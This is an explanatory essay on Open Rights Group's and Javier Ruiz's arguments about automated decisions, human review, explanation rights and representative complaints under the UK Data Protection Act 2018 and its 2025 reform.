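# Javier Ruiz Diaz and Open Rights Group on automated decisions and the UK Data Protection Act 2018

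## Ruiz, Open Rights Group and the law they argued about

The Data Protection Act 2018 is the main British statute on the use of personal information. It replaced the Data Protection Act 1998 and took effect on 25 May 2018, the day the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Parliament spent eight months on the Bill, which raised the question of what people may demand when a computer alone refuses them a benefit or a loan. They may want a person to review the decision, the reasons for it, or a copy of the data the computer used. If they do not know that a computer decided, they may need someone else to complain for them. The GDPR settled some of this for the whole EU and left the rest to national parliaments, so campaigners in Britain could press Parliament on the points left open.

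Javier Ruiz Diaz, one of those campaigners, was policy director of Open Rights Group (ORG) in 2017 and 2018. ORG's pages call him Javier Ruiz. Automated decisions seem to have been a small part of his work. According to GISWatch's *Javier Ruiz*, a contributor profile, he covered open data, state surveillance and copyright reform at ORG, after some years of building citizen media platforms and supporting social movements in Europe and Latin America. about:intel's *Javier Ruiz*, another profile from his time at ORG, also lists him as a member of the government's Expert Advisory Group on Digital Trade. By October 2025 he was technology and human rights lead at Amnesty International UK, and in that role he told a parliamentary committee that the safeguards people now have over their personal data, including their means of finding out what happens to it, "do not seem to work at all" (Joint Committee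 on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025, uncorrected transcript).

Open Rights Group (ORG) is a non-profit company that campaigns for privacy and free speech online through lobbying, court cases and technical projects. In autumn 2017 it counted just over 3,000 active supporters, with local groups across the UK.

### Why an EU regulation needed a British Act

An EU directive sets an aim that each member state must pass its own law to meet, while an EU regulation is law in every member state as it stands. The GDPR is a regulation, so Parliament did not appear to need to do anything for it to take effect. In the UK Government's *Call for views on the General Data Protection Regulation derogations* (2017), ministers told the public that it would become part of UK law automatically on 25 May 2018.

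The GDPR contains derogations, points on which each member state may set its own rule or exemption. For example, states can choose any age from 13 to 16 at which a child can agree alone to an online service's use of their data, and Britain chose 13. Article 23 is much broader. It allows a state to restrict people's data rights by law for purposes such as national security, the prevention of crime or "other important objectives of general public interests", provided that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The government pointed out in its call for views that such restrictions may affect all the individual rights in Articles 12 to 22, which include the rules on automated decisions. The immigration exemption, which ORG fought hardest of all, was a restriction of this sort.

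The House of Lords Constitution Committee gave the other reasons in autumn 2017, in UK Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017). The EU had passed a separate Law Enforcement Directive for police forces and other criminal justice bodies, and a directive needs national legislation. National security lies outside the EU's powers, so if Parliament wanted data protection rules for the intelligence services, it had to write them. The Act therefore has one part that supplements the GDPR, another for law enforcement and a third for the intelligence services. Article 22 of the GDPR, on automated decisions, applies to a lender or a benefits office but not to a police force investigating a crime, although the Law Enforcement Directive has similar provisions.

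The government planned to keep the GDPR in British law after Brexit, and it wanted personal data to keep flowing between the UK and the EU. In its *Response to DCMS call for Views on GDPR Derogations*, ORG warned that if Britain used its discretion over derogations to diverge, the EU might no longer consider British law good enough to allow data transfers, and the result "would be an economic disaster".

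### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right applies only when a decision is both solely automated and has one of these effects. *Removing the Right to Human Review*, a later Open Rights Group paper, quotes the rule.

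For Article 22 to apply, the decision must be solely automated. In its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, the advisory body in which the EU's data protection regulators then sat, explained this condition with two online loans. In the first, software profiles the applicant and a member of staff uses the profile to decide. In the second, an algorithm decides and the applicant gets the answer automatically, with no "prior and meaningful assessment by a human". The Working Party said that only the second falls under Article 22. On this reading, a clerk who merely passes on the computer's answer does not take the decision outside the article, because the clerk's involvement is not a meaningful assessment.

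The decision must also have a legal effect on the person or "similarly significantly" affect them. Losing a benefit you are legally entitled to is a legal effect. A bank's refusal to lend doesn't change anyone's legal rights, because nobody has a right to a loan. But it can affect a person's life just as much, and "similarly significantly" is meant to cover such cases.

Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, reliability or performance at work. Paragraph 1 mentions profiling but does not require it. The Working Party illustrates the difference with speeding fines. A system that imposes a fine purely on the evidence of a roadside camera makes an automated decision without necessarily profiling anyone. It also profiles if it tracks a motorist's habits over time and uses them to set the fine.

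Paragraph 1 is also unclear about who has to act. It uses the word "right", which suggests that an organisation may let its software make decisions until somebody objects. The Working Party read it instead as a general prohibition. On that reading, the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used, must qualify for an exception before its software decides anything, and the person affected need not do or know anything. The prohibition therefore protects people far better when they don't know that a computer is judging them.

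Paragraph 2 supplies three exceptions.

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. An online lender that approves or refuses instant loans by software would rely on this one, though it would have to show that the software was necessary and not merely cheap.
- **Authorisation by law.** EU or national law permits the decision and also lays down "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. An example would be a benefits office whose computer stops a payment under an Act that allows it to.
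- **Explicit consent.** The person has expressly agreed. An insurer with a perfectly good claims department might offer customers an instant verdict from a program, and some might accept.

Where an automated decision is based on a contract or explicit consent, paragraph 3 requires the controller to provide safeguards. These must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, the GDPR requires that law to include "suitable measures", but does not specify that these must include human intervention.

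Paragraph 4 limits the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. Decisions under any of the exceptions may be based on such data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits its use for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

Two people turned down by a computer may therefore have different rights. A loan applicant can insist that somebody at the lender reconsider, but a benefit claimant's rights depend on what Parliament has written into British law. The Bill would contain the general rules for such cases.

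### From call for views to royal assent

The government began by calling for views on the derogations on 12 April 2017, and gave the public four weeks to reply. The document lists Article 22 in a single line under "Rights and Remedies", next to the right to erasure, without describing the choice or indicating what the government had in mind. ORG complained that with no background "only experts can practically respond", and attributed this to a severe lack of resources in the department. The UK Government's page, *General Data Protection Regulation*, reports 324 responses, although its figures of 155 from individuals and 170 from organisations add up to 325.

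Ministers announced a Bill in the Queen's Speech that summer and published a statement of intent on 7 August. Lord Ashton of Hyde, a junior minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, introduced the Bill in the House of Lords on 13 September 2017. ORG had asked for primary legislation, so that Parliament could debate the new regime in full, and for a single law that also covered the Law Enforcement Directive. The Bill met both requests, though nothing shows that ORG's paper was the reason.

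Peers held the second reading, the debate on a bill's general principles, on 10 October. They began line-by-line work in committee on 30 October and reached the report stage, their next chance to amend the text, on 11 December (Parallel Parliament, *All 9 Baroness Hamwee contributions to the Data Protection Act 2018*). The Commons stages followed in 2018. MPs reached their report stage on 9 May, the date on a briefing for it by the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association (ILPA, 2018). The bill received royal assent on 23 May, two days before the GDPR applied.

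### The surviving documents and who speaks in them

ORG's main papers on the Bill, in date order, are these:

- Late April or early May 2017: the response to the call for views. Open Rights Group speaks, with no named author.
- Between 13 September and 10 October 2017: a briefing for peers before second reading. Open Rights Group speaks, again with no named author.
- For 31 October 2017: Ruiz's *Brief for oral evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee* on Artificial Intelligence. Ruiz speaks, as ORG's policy director.
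- December 2017: Open Rights Group and the3million's *Immigration Exemptions in the Data Protection Bill Need To Be Removed*. ORG speaks jointly with the3million, a grassroots organisation of EU citizens in the UK.
- Early 2018: a second joint briefing, for the Commons second reading. Open Rights Group and the3million speak.

Only the December briefing is dated, so the other dates have to be worked out. ORG treats the Digital Economy Act 2017 as law in its response to the call for views, so it must have finished the response after the Act received royal assent on 27 April. The call closed on 10 May. ORG mentions the Bill's introduction in its briefing for peers and urges support at the coming debate, so it wrote the briefing between the two. The date of Ruiz's session comes from the committee's witness list, in UK Parliament's *"Who should own your data?" Committee asks experts*. The two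 groups cite a news story of 31 January 2018 in the second joint briefing, so they cannot have finished it before then.

The smaller items include a point-by-point reply to ministers, Open Rights Group's *Immigration Exemptions*, and joint written evidence that Open Rights Group and the3million sent to the Commons committee on the Bill. All of these concern immigration.

Of the papers discussed here, only the notes for the Lords AI committee can safely be attributed to Ruiz. A policy director would normally contribute to the unsigned papers, but nothing in them shows what he wrote, if anything. He prepared the notes beforehand, and UK Parliament's *AI oral evidence volume* lists the transcript of what he actually said to the committee under questions 65 to 75. The response to the call for views is even harder to attribute, because ORG states that it "relies heavily" on a joint analysis by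 European civil society groups, including Privacy International, Bits of Freedom and Access Now. Its argument about Article 22 may have come from any of them.

ORG's argument about automated decisions is short. It gave Article 22 four paragraphs in a response covering about twenty articles of the GDPR. It gave nine to Article 80, on the power of non-profit bodies to act for data subjects (the people the data is about), and called those provisions "the main priority for civil society". Its briefing for peers is entirely about complaints that such bodies could bring without a mandate from anyone affected, and does not mention automated decisions. Ruiz's notes cover eight questions, but most of the text is about who owns what an AI system learns from public data, with the health service's contracts with DeepMind, Google's AI company, as the main example. He wrote one sentence on automated decisions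 under the GDPR, saying that the rights to explanation and objection are very limited. The December briefing with the3million has one line on the subject, a warning that the immigration exemption would let the Home Office use automated decision-making "without safeguards". The Commons briefing does not mention automated decisions.

Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Bill 2017*, a page on its wiki, includes notes on the Lords second reading that follow the same priorities. The notes record which peers spoke for and against complaints without a mandate, then list the other topics of the debate, including blockchain but not automated decisions. By contrast, Privacy International (2017), a London campaign group, gave automated decision-making a numbered section in its briefing on the Bill, calling the safeguards insufficient and asking for concrete additions.

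## Human review of automated decisions authorised by law

Open Rights Group made its case for human review in spring 2017, some months before the Bill was introduced. Its response to the call for views dealt with Article 22(2)(b), the exception for decisions authorised by law. It pointed out that the exception was wide, because such a law can cover private companies as well as public bodies and can apply to people who have neither signed a contract nor given consent.

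A law authorising automated decisions must contain "suitable measures" to protect people. ORG objected that these measures need not include human intervention and a right to contest the decision, which are the required minimum for decisions based on contract or consent. A government could therefore provide weaker protection and call it suitable. ORG found it "difficult to see" what other safeguard could be as effective as these two, and therefore "suitable".

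If ORG was right, the GDPR already required human review in these cases without listing it, and a British law that left it out would breach the regulation. But the GDPR's drafters listed human intervention for the other two exceptions, which suggests that they left it out of this one on purpose. A state could also argue for other safeguards, such as regular tests of the software, which might protect more people than a review that few of them request. ORG did not discuss such alternatives.

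ORG applied its argument to the Digital Economy Act 2017, which Parliament had just passed. The Act gave ministers what ORG called "vast new powers" to share data, and ORG expected public bodies to use them for automated profiling. It complained that the Act contained no safeguards against this. If codes of practice were to supply the safeguards instead, ORG wanted them to be "fully enforceable" and to deal specifically with profiling. The demand follows from the wording of Article 22(2)(b), which requires the law that authorises a decision to protect the person as well, because a code hardly provides that protection if officials can ignore it without consequence.

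### What ORG took from its European allies

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that includes ORG, produced the joint analysis behind ORG's response and published it in July 2016 in full and short versions. In its announcement, *PROCEED WITH CAUTION* (2016), EDRi thanked Chris Pounder for the initial analysis and Douwe Korff for an extensive assessment of the options.

The short version treats Article 22(2)(b) mainly as a problem of secrecy and does not mention human intervention. EDRi warned that the article "allows completely secret automated profiling" with undefined safeguards, and urged states not to authorise this for companies without informing the people affected. It also wanted European regulators to issue guidance on common safeguards first, and national regulators to approve any profiling by public authorities in advance.

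The complaint about the Digital Economy Act and the demand for enforceable codes must be ORG's own, since that Act became law nine months after EDRi published its analysis. ORG's wish for legislation to follow the regulators' guidance closely resembles a passage in EDRi's text. The source of the central point about human intervention is less certain. It may have come from the full version of EDRi's analysis, which ORG cites, since ORG reuses EDRi's sentences elsewhere in its response. Both organisations object in the same words to "excessive freedom to joint controllers", meaning organisations that share responsibility for data.

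### What section 14 required

The Bill that ministers introduced in September 2017 did provide for review. Clause 13, which became section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, applied to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if a law required or authorised it and neither the contract exception nor the consent exception covered it. When a computer alone made such a decision, the procedure was this:

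1. The controller had to tell the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that the decision was solely automated.
2. The person then had one month from receiving the notice to ask the controller either to reconsider the decision or to take a new one that was not solely automated.
3. The controller had to consider the request, along with any relevant information the person sent, and comply with it. It then had to write back with the steps it had taken and the outcome, normally within a month, though it could take up to two months more where necessary.

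This procedure answered most of ORG's worry. People could get a human decision and give their side, and the notice dealt with much of the secrecy that troubled EDRi. However, there is no evidence that ORG brought the procedure about. The Data Protection Act 1998 already had a similar one, with 21 days to make the request, and the new Bill kept that period until MPs extended it.

Section 14 still left gaps. A request to "reconsider" did not expressly oblige the controller to involve a person, so anyone who wanted a person to decide had to ask for a new decision. The section did not require the reviewer to have the authority or training to overturn the automated decision. It did not suspend the original decision, so a refusal stood while the person waited. It did not cover people whom software had profiled if an official then made the decision, although ORG's concern about the Digital Economy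 Act was profiling. Ministers could add safeguards by regulations but did not have to. The section also did not require the controller to give reasons for the original decision, an omission that is part of the dispute over the right to explanation.

### The attempts to strengthen it

Peers debated clause 13 in committee on 13 November 2017 (Parallel Parliament, 2017). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who chaired the Lords committee on artificial intelligence, moved amendment 74. It would have defined a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful input by a natural person", in line with the Working Party's guidance.

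Lord Ashton, the minister, agreed that token involvement would not count, but saw no need to write the proposed definition into the bill because, he said, it was "precisely the meaning that that phrase already has". Lord Lucas, a Conservative, was unpersuaded. He described how large employers use software to score a couple of thousand applicants, after which a manager with time for a hundred interviews draws a line across the list. The manager has made a decision, but without understanding how the software produced the scores. Lord Ashton promised to study the point, and Lord Clement-Jones withdrew the amendment.

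Lord Clement-Jones tried again at report stage on 13 December, with better reasons for putting the definition in the statute. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017), he said that German courts had read "solely" narrowly in the older EU directive, and he asked what would become of the European regulators' guidance on "meaningful" involvement after Brexit. A minister's assurance may help a court interpret an unclear statute, but it does not bind a controller the way a statutory definition would. The government replied that the Bill's safeguards were already adequate, and he withdrew again.

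A second group of amendments concerned human rights. Amendment 75, also before the Lords in November, would have barred solely automated decisions under this exception whenever they engaged a person's rights under the Human Rights Act 1998. Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb, a Green peer, spoke for it and thanked the civil liberties organisation Liberty. When she brought her amendments back in December, she told the House that Liberty had drafted them, according to the record on Parallel Parliament.

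Lord Ashton objected to the word "engage". Almost any decision that uses personal data engages the right to respect for private life, even when the decision is lawful, so the amendment would have banned nearly everything the exception allowed. Baroness Jones replied that ministers had confused processing with deciding. A computer could collect and analyse the data and even recommend a result, provided a human made the final decision. Her reply explains what she wanted but doesn't remove the difficulty, because a trivial decision engages the same right as a grave one. An amendment limited to decisions that seriously interfere with someone's rights would have been harder to dismiss. Peers did not vote on amendment 75 in November, and her December version did not become law either.

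MPs considered the same two ideas in committee on 13 March 2018. Liam Byrne, for Labour, moved amendment 153 on human rights. Its explanatory note closely matches Lord Clement-Jones's explanation of amendment 75, so the proposal probably originated with Liberty. Brendan O'Hara of the Scottish National Party spoke for amendment 130, which again required human involvement to be meaningful. Margot James, the minister, repeated Lord Ashton's objection on human rights and relied on the right to have a decision retaken, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [ Lords ] (Second sitting) Debate* (2018).

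Byrne then asked how anyone could retake a decision to stop and search a person in the street. James accepted that "certain things cannot be undone". Byrne's example would have come under the separate rules for police, but it shows the limit of any review after the event. A benefits office that pays arrears after a review cannot so easily undo an eviction that followed from the missing payments.

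Parallel Parliament shows that O'Hara chose not to press his amendment after the chair advised him that MPs might have a better chance of debating it at report stage if he held it back. Neither his definition nor Byrne's exclusion became part of the Act. The committee accepted the government's amendment to replace 21 days with one month, which brought the clause into line with the GDPR's other time limits.

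Outside Parliament, Privacy International did the most sustained work on these clauses. Its briefing for the Lords committee stage had an annex on automated decision-making, and at report stage the group proposed amendments to clause 13 and to the parallel clauses for police and intelligence services. In April 2018 Privacy International (2018) was still asking MPs to exclude decisions that affect human rights. Big Brother Watch, another privacy group, received no credit in the November debate on clause 13.

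ORG did not either, and no briefing by it on this clause has been found. Lord Lucas thanked ORG earlier the same evening, but for an amendment on age checks for pornography sites.

### The law since February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Controllers can now generally let a computer alone make a significant decision without the contract, legal authority or explicit consent that Article 22 required, provided they have safeguards and a lawful basis for using the data.

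- **Article 22A** defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.
- **Article 22B** keeps a restriction for sensitive data. A computer alone may use it for a significant decision only with explicit consent, or where the decision is necessary for a contract or a law requires or authorises it and there is also a substantial public interest. The article separately bans solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for using data.
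- **Article 22C** contains the safeguards. The controller must give people information about the decision, and must enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- **Article 22D** lets the Secretary of State decide by regulations, with Parliament's approval, which cases count as meaningful human involvement and which effects count as significant. The minister may also add to the safeguards.

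Two of the arguments from 2017 succeeded in this Act. The definition that Lord Clement-Jones and O'Hara wanted is now in the statute, in very similar words, although a minister can alter its reach. Human intervention and the right to contest, which ORG had found missing from the GDPR's rule for decisions authorised by law, are now compulsory for those decisions too. But the same Act also lets far more organisations leave significant decisions to computers.

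The new safeguards are also less specific than section 14. Article 22C requires "information" but does not itself specify a prompt written notice. It provides for human intervention but does not expressly require a new decision or a written account of the outcome. It is more generous in one respect, because it sets no one-month deadline for the person's request.

The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under the Act's Commencement No. 6 regulations (2026), section 14 continues to govern decisions taken before that date. It has no effect on later ones, because it supplemented Article 22(2)(b), which no longer exists in British law. On 31 March the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, updated its draft guidance to match the new rules. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* covers how to tell whether a decision falls under Article 22A,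 and the update adds a section on safeguards.

Police and intelligence services have had their own rules throughout. Section 50 of the Data Protection Act 2018 gave people a similar right to notice and review when police forces made solely automated decisions under legal authority, and the Act had separate provisions for the intelligence services. The 2025 Act gives people much the same four safeguards against the police as Article 22C does against other controllers. A force may withhold them to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect public or national security, among other reasons, provided that a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The person affected might never know that this had happened. The test is looser still for the intelligence services, whose decisions fall outside the rules on "entirely automated" decisions if the process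 includes an opportunity for somebody to accept, reject or influence them, even if nobody takes it.

The government's case for the change was largely economic. The previous, Conservative government had proposed a similar reform in an earlier Bill, which did not become law. Its minister, Lord Camrose, told the Lords in December 2023 that the Bill would allow "responsible automated decision-making" with human intervention where people requested it, and would bring a benefit of £10.6 billion over ten years, according to *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, an account by the data governance campaign Connected by Data. That figure covers the whole Bill, so it does not measure the value of looser rules on automated decisions. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes quotes Labour ministers promoting the later Bill in similar terms, as a way to "harness the power of data for economic growth".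 Holmes called the clause on automated decisions one of the Bill's more controversial elements and noted that Lord Clement-Jones had said it "won't wash".

ORG, which had different staff by then, opposed the change. The title of its paper, *Removing the Right to Human Review*, is too strong for the enacted law, because Article 22C still entitles people to human intervention. The better objection is that the new law leaves more of the work to the people affected, who must object after the decision is made. Many who could object will not, because they do not understand the notice or have more urgent things to do after losing a payment.

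### One refusal under three sets of rules

Suppose an Act allows a council's computer to refuse help with housing costs based only on the claimant's income and rent. This example ignores claimants' separate rights of appeal under social security law. The computer refuses a woman's claim because it has counted wages from a job she lost in January. The refusal letter reaches her on Monday 4 March 2019.

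If she had only the wording of the GDPR to protect her, her position would depend on the imaginary Act. The Act might require the council to have its software audited every year, and the council could argue that this was a suitable measure. ORG would have disputed that. While her rent went unpaid, she would have had to persuade the regulator or a court that "suitable" measures included review by a person.

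Section 14 puts her in a much better position. The council must tell her in writing that a computer alone made the decision, and she has until 4 April to respond. On 25 March she sends proof that the job has ended and asks for a new decision. The council must take the proof into account, make a decision that is not solely automated, and write to her with the outcome by 25 April, or by 25 June if it can justify the longer period. The official must look at her claim but may still refuse it.

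Suppose the same letter arrives on 4 March 2026. The council no longer needs an Act that permits the computer to decide, because income and rent are not sensitive data. It must give her information about the decision, let her send the proof, provide human intervention if she wants it and allow her to contest the refusal. If she waits until May to respond, Article 22C does not bar her, as section 14 would have done. But she has no express right to a fresh decision, and if the council's "human intervention" is a call handler who reads the computer's answer back to her, she will have to argue that this is not enough. If the computer had refused the claim on 4 February 2026, one day before the new rules took effect, she could still have demanded a new decision under section 14.

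## Explanations, and complaints without a named victim

A right to human review does little for people who do not know why a computer refused them, or that a computer was involved. Ruiz raised both problems in his notes for the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee heard him on 31 October 2017, while peers were debating the Bill. He appeared with Frederike Kaltheuner of Privacy International and Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute, according to Open Rights Group's *Oral evidence to House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.

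Ruiz wrote that the GDPR "provides very limited rights to explanations and objection to automated profiling", but he did not ask Parliament to extend either right. He singled out a different change, letting non-profit bodies bring cases without instructions from anyone affected. He thought this particularly important for AI because "people may not know they are affected". He did not argue either point further in his notes, and the only recommendation he wanted from the committee was for guidelines on how public bodies buy AI systems.

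An engineer at a leading AI company had told ORG that the company could not fully share what a system had learned without handing over the whole model. Ruiz thought people might fully trust software only if its source code was open, though he accepted that some machine learning would remain hard to understand even then. As a compromise, he suggested companies could open proprietary software to inspection without giving anyone the right to reuse it. Inspectors might also need the data to test whether they could reproduce the results. Ruiz compared this to biological medicines, where others can check a company's trial data but cannot exploit it commercially for some years.

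This kind of inspection would mostly help regulators and researchers. They might find that a lender's model relies heavily on postcodes, but a rejected applicant also needs to know what in her own file counted against her.

Ruiz left the committee's question about prejudice in training data to Privacy International, but added that "even without bias we may disagree with a computer decision." Suppose a council's program ranks housing applicants only by their time on the waiting list. The program may treat every ethnic group equally, but a family with a seriously ill child could still think the rule is wrong. An explanation would tell the family what the rule is, but an official who reviewed the case under the same rule would reach the same result. Somebody has to be responsible for choosing the rule, and Ruiz's notes warn against using AI to avoid such choices.

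### The dispute over a right to explanation

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, and Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, gave evidence to the same committee. Their questions come just before Ruiz's in the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. Wachter had recently published *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) with Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. They argued that the GDPR requires only the general explanation, and called this a right to be informed.

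They began by arguing that Article 22 does not include a right to an explanation of a decision. The right is mentioned only in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding. The European Parliament had wanted the right in the article itself, but the negotiators left it out of the final list of safeguards.

The other possible source was Articles 13 to 15, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Under Article 13, a controller must provide this information when it collects the data. No decision has been made at that point, so the controller can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15, on subject access requests, uses the same words, and Wachter and her co-authors gave them the same meaning.

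Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted the distinction between the two kinds of explanation, because a complete account of how a system works, applied to somebody's data, also explains that person's result. This second argument is convincing for a credit score that adds up points for income and years at an address, but much less so for a large neural network, whose complete description would be useless to almost any applicant.

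Selbst and Powles had the better reading of Article 15. People can make a subject access request after a decision, so the argument from timing that works for Article 13 is harder to apply to Article 15. But in October 2017 no court had settled the question, and Ruiz could reasonably call the right "very limited" when a controller could plausibly deny it.

He was also correct about the right to object. Article 21 lets people stop the use of their data for direct marketing at any time. Otherwise it applies only when the controller relies on a public task or its own legitimate interests, and the controller can keep using the data if it shows compelling grounds. A borrower cannot object under this article if her lender profiles her because a contract requires it.

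In its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, the Lords committee went further than Ruiz. It concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system can generate a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. Parliament did not put the principle into the Act.

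### What the Court of Justice decided in 2025

The EU Court of Justice ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked the credit agency for the logic behind the assessment and spent years trying to get a usable answer. The agency had supplied only the assessment, but the Court had already held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

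The Court held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The controller must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Sending a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough, but it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. For instance, an applicant might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed explanations of this kind as something controllers could provide without explaining how the whole model works.

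Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court said that a controller making this argument must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This is close to Ruiz's idea of inspection without a right to reuse, although he was thinking of access to whole models, while the Court was considering the assessment of one person.

Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, British courts may "have regard" to the ruling but need not follow it, because the Court of Justice made it after the end of 2020. A British claimant has a good case for relying on it, because the UK GDPR still contains the phrase about meaningful information. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets a judge examine disputed material in an access case before the claimant sees it. But a controller can argue for the narrower reading, and the new Article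 22C does not expressly require reasons.

British regulators have tried to fill the gap with advice. In 2020 the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published guidance on explaining AI decisions. It grew out of a proposal in the government's 2017 AI review, which Ruiz had criticised in his notes. He thought the ICO's remit was too narrow, because AI raised problems of discrimination, competition and financial abuse as well as data protection. The guidance helps organisations that want to explain their decisions, but people cannot sue an organisation for breaching it.

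Ruiz's first claim is therefore now more accurate in Britain than in the EU. But even the EU right depends on a request, and people make requests only when they suspect a problem.

### Who may complain

Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit body that works on data protection in the public interest to act for them. The body can then complain to the ICO, take the ICO to court if it fails to deal with the complaint, or sue the controller. Article 80(2) lets a state allow such bodies to take these three steps without being authorised. It does not cover compensation, which a body can claim only for people who have authorised it. The Bill adopted Article 80(1) but not Article 80(2).

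Open Rights Group (ORG) had asked for both in spring 2017, arguing that the GDPR's heavy fines would achieve little unless someone took "initial action". In its briefing for peers that autumn, ORG explained why the people affected often would not take that action themselves. It described Olive Cooke, a pensioner who received more than 2,000 charity mailings a year. Of 99 charities sampled, 70 had obtained her details from a third party. She had never given these charities her address, and might not have known how to get it removed. ORG also cited a survey in which two-thirds of the websites examined collected children's personal information, while only a third had effective controls limiting this. ORG wrote that regulators had promised to follow up but had taken no enforcement action.

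Both examples show how hard it is to notice data passing between organisations, and Ruiz applied the same reasoning to AI. The argument is probably stronger there, because Cooke could at least see the letters arriving, whereas a job applicant screened out by a program receives the same rejection as any other unsuccessful candidate.

ORG also argued that consumers already had this kind of help. Citizens Advice, Which? and two other bodies could bring "super-complaints" to the Financial Conduct Authority, and ORG said this system had helped expose the mis-selling of payment protection insurance, which banks had sold to many borrowers who could never have claimed on it. The comparison is imperfect, because a super-complaint obliges a regulator to respond to evidence that a market is harming consumers but does not allow the complainant to sue a company. ORG's second example, the power of Which?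 to seek court orders against traders who break consumer law, is closer to Article 80(2).

Peers debated the change in committee in November 2017. Open Rights Group told supporters in its *ORG policy update 24 November 2017* (2017) that the amendments would let independent privacy bodies represent people without naming them. Labour and Liberal Democrat peers supported the change, as did Denham, the Information Commissioner. She argued, much as Ruiz did, that people cannot be expected to exercise their rights over their data if they do not know what an organisation is doing with it.

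Ministers replied that Article 80(1) gave people enough help and that individuals should decide for themselves whether to pursue a complaint. They also feared more litigation. A group with evidence of wrongdoing could in any case send it to the Commissioner, who could investigate without a complaint.

The point about choice has some force, since a person may have good reasons to avoid a dispute with an employer or the Home Office. But a complaint about a company's general practice need not identify anyone. The fear of litigation is less convincing because Article 80(2) excludes compensation, though a successful case might encourage people to bring their own claims. The Commissioner can ignore a tip-off, whereas a formal complaint comes with a right to hear about its progress within three months and to go to court if the Commissioner does nothing. Those rights matter most to a campaign group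 that thinks the Commissioner is too timid.

### The review and its result

The government refused to grant the power but agreed to a review. Section 189 of the Act required ministers to examine how representation with a mandate was working, consider whether to allow it without one, and report to Parliament. Section 190 allowed them to make the change afterwards by regulations, without another Act.

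Ministers called for evidence in 2020 and reported in February 2021. They decided against any change because they had found too little evidence of systemic failings to justify new court proceedings. They were also not convinced that the benefits to the public would outweigh the burden on businesses, the ICO and judges.

This reasoning does not fully address the argument that Ruiz and Denham had made. If people fail to complain because they do not know what has happened to them, one would expect few complaints whether or not the system is working. Ministers would have needed other evidence, such as audits of organisations that nobody had complained about. But a non-profit body also has to find out about a hidden system before it can complain, and Article 80(2) would not have given it any power to search.

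Later that year the Supreme Court also blocked a claim for damages on behalf of about four million people who had not individually authorised it. Richard Lloyd, a former head of Which?, had sued Google for secretly tracking iPhone users. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021) the judges held that he could not recover damages under the Data Protection Act 1998 without proving what each person had suffered. Article 80(2) would not have helped him get compensation, but it could have allowed a non-profit body to ask a court to stop such tracking.

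In the EU, by contrast, the Court of Justice in 2022 allowed a German consumer federation to sue Meta over its handling of data. The federation did not need a mandate, nor did it have to identify any particular person whose rights Meta had infringed.

The power in section 190 remains unused in Britain. The 2025 Act did not introduce complaints without a mandate. It requires controllers to give people a way to complain to them directly and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, which helps only people who already have a grievance.

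### Ruiz's evidence in 2025

Ruiz returned to these problems on 29 October 2025, when he spoke for Amnesty International UK to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers. The committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) records his answers in full. He said that AI systems produce probabilities, while the organisations using them act as if the results were certain. When people lose benefits or are stopped by police, he said, the message is "we know this is happening" and not "we think".

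Suppose a fraud model flags 1,000 claimants, of whom 700 have committed fraud. If the department suspends all 1,000 claimants' payments and sends them the same letter, the 300 innocent people cannot tell how weak the evidence against them was. Officials can raise the threshold so that the model flags fewer innocent people, but it will then miss more of the guilty. Ruiz complained that this trade-off is not acknowledged in policy. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice described might not reveal it either, because a controller could say which data counted against a claimant without saying how often the model is wrong.

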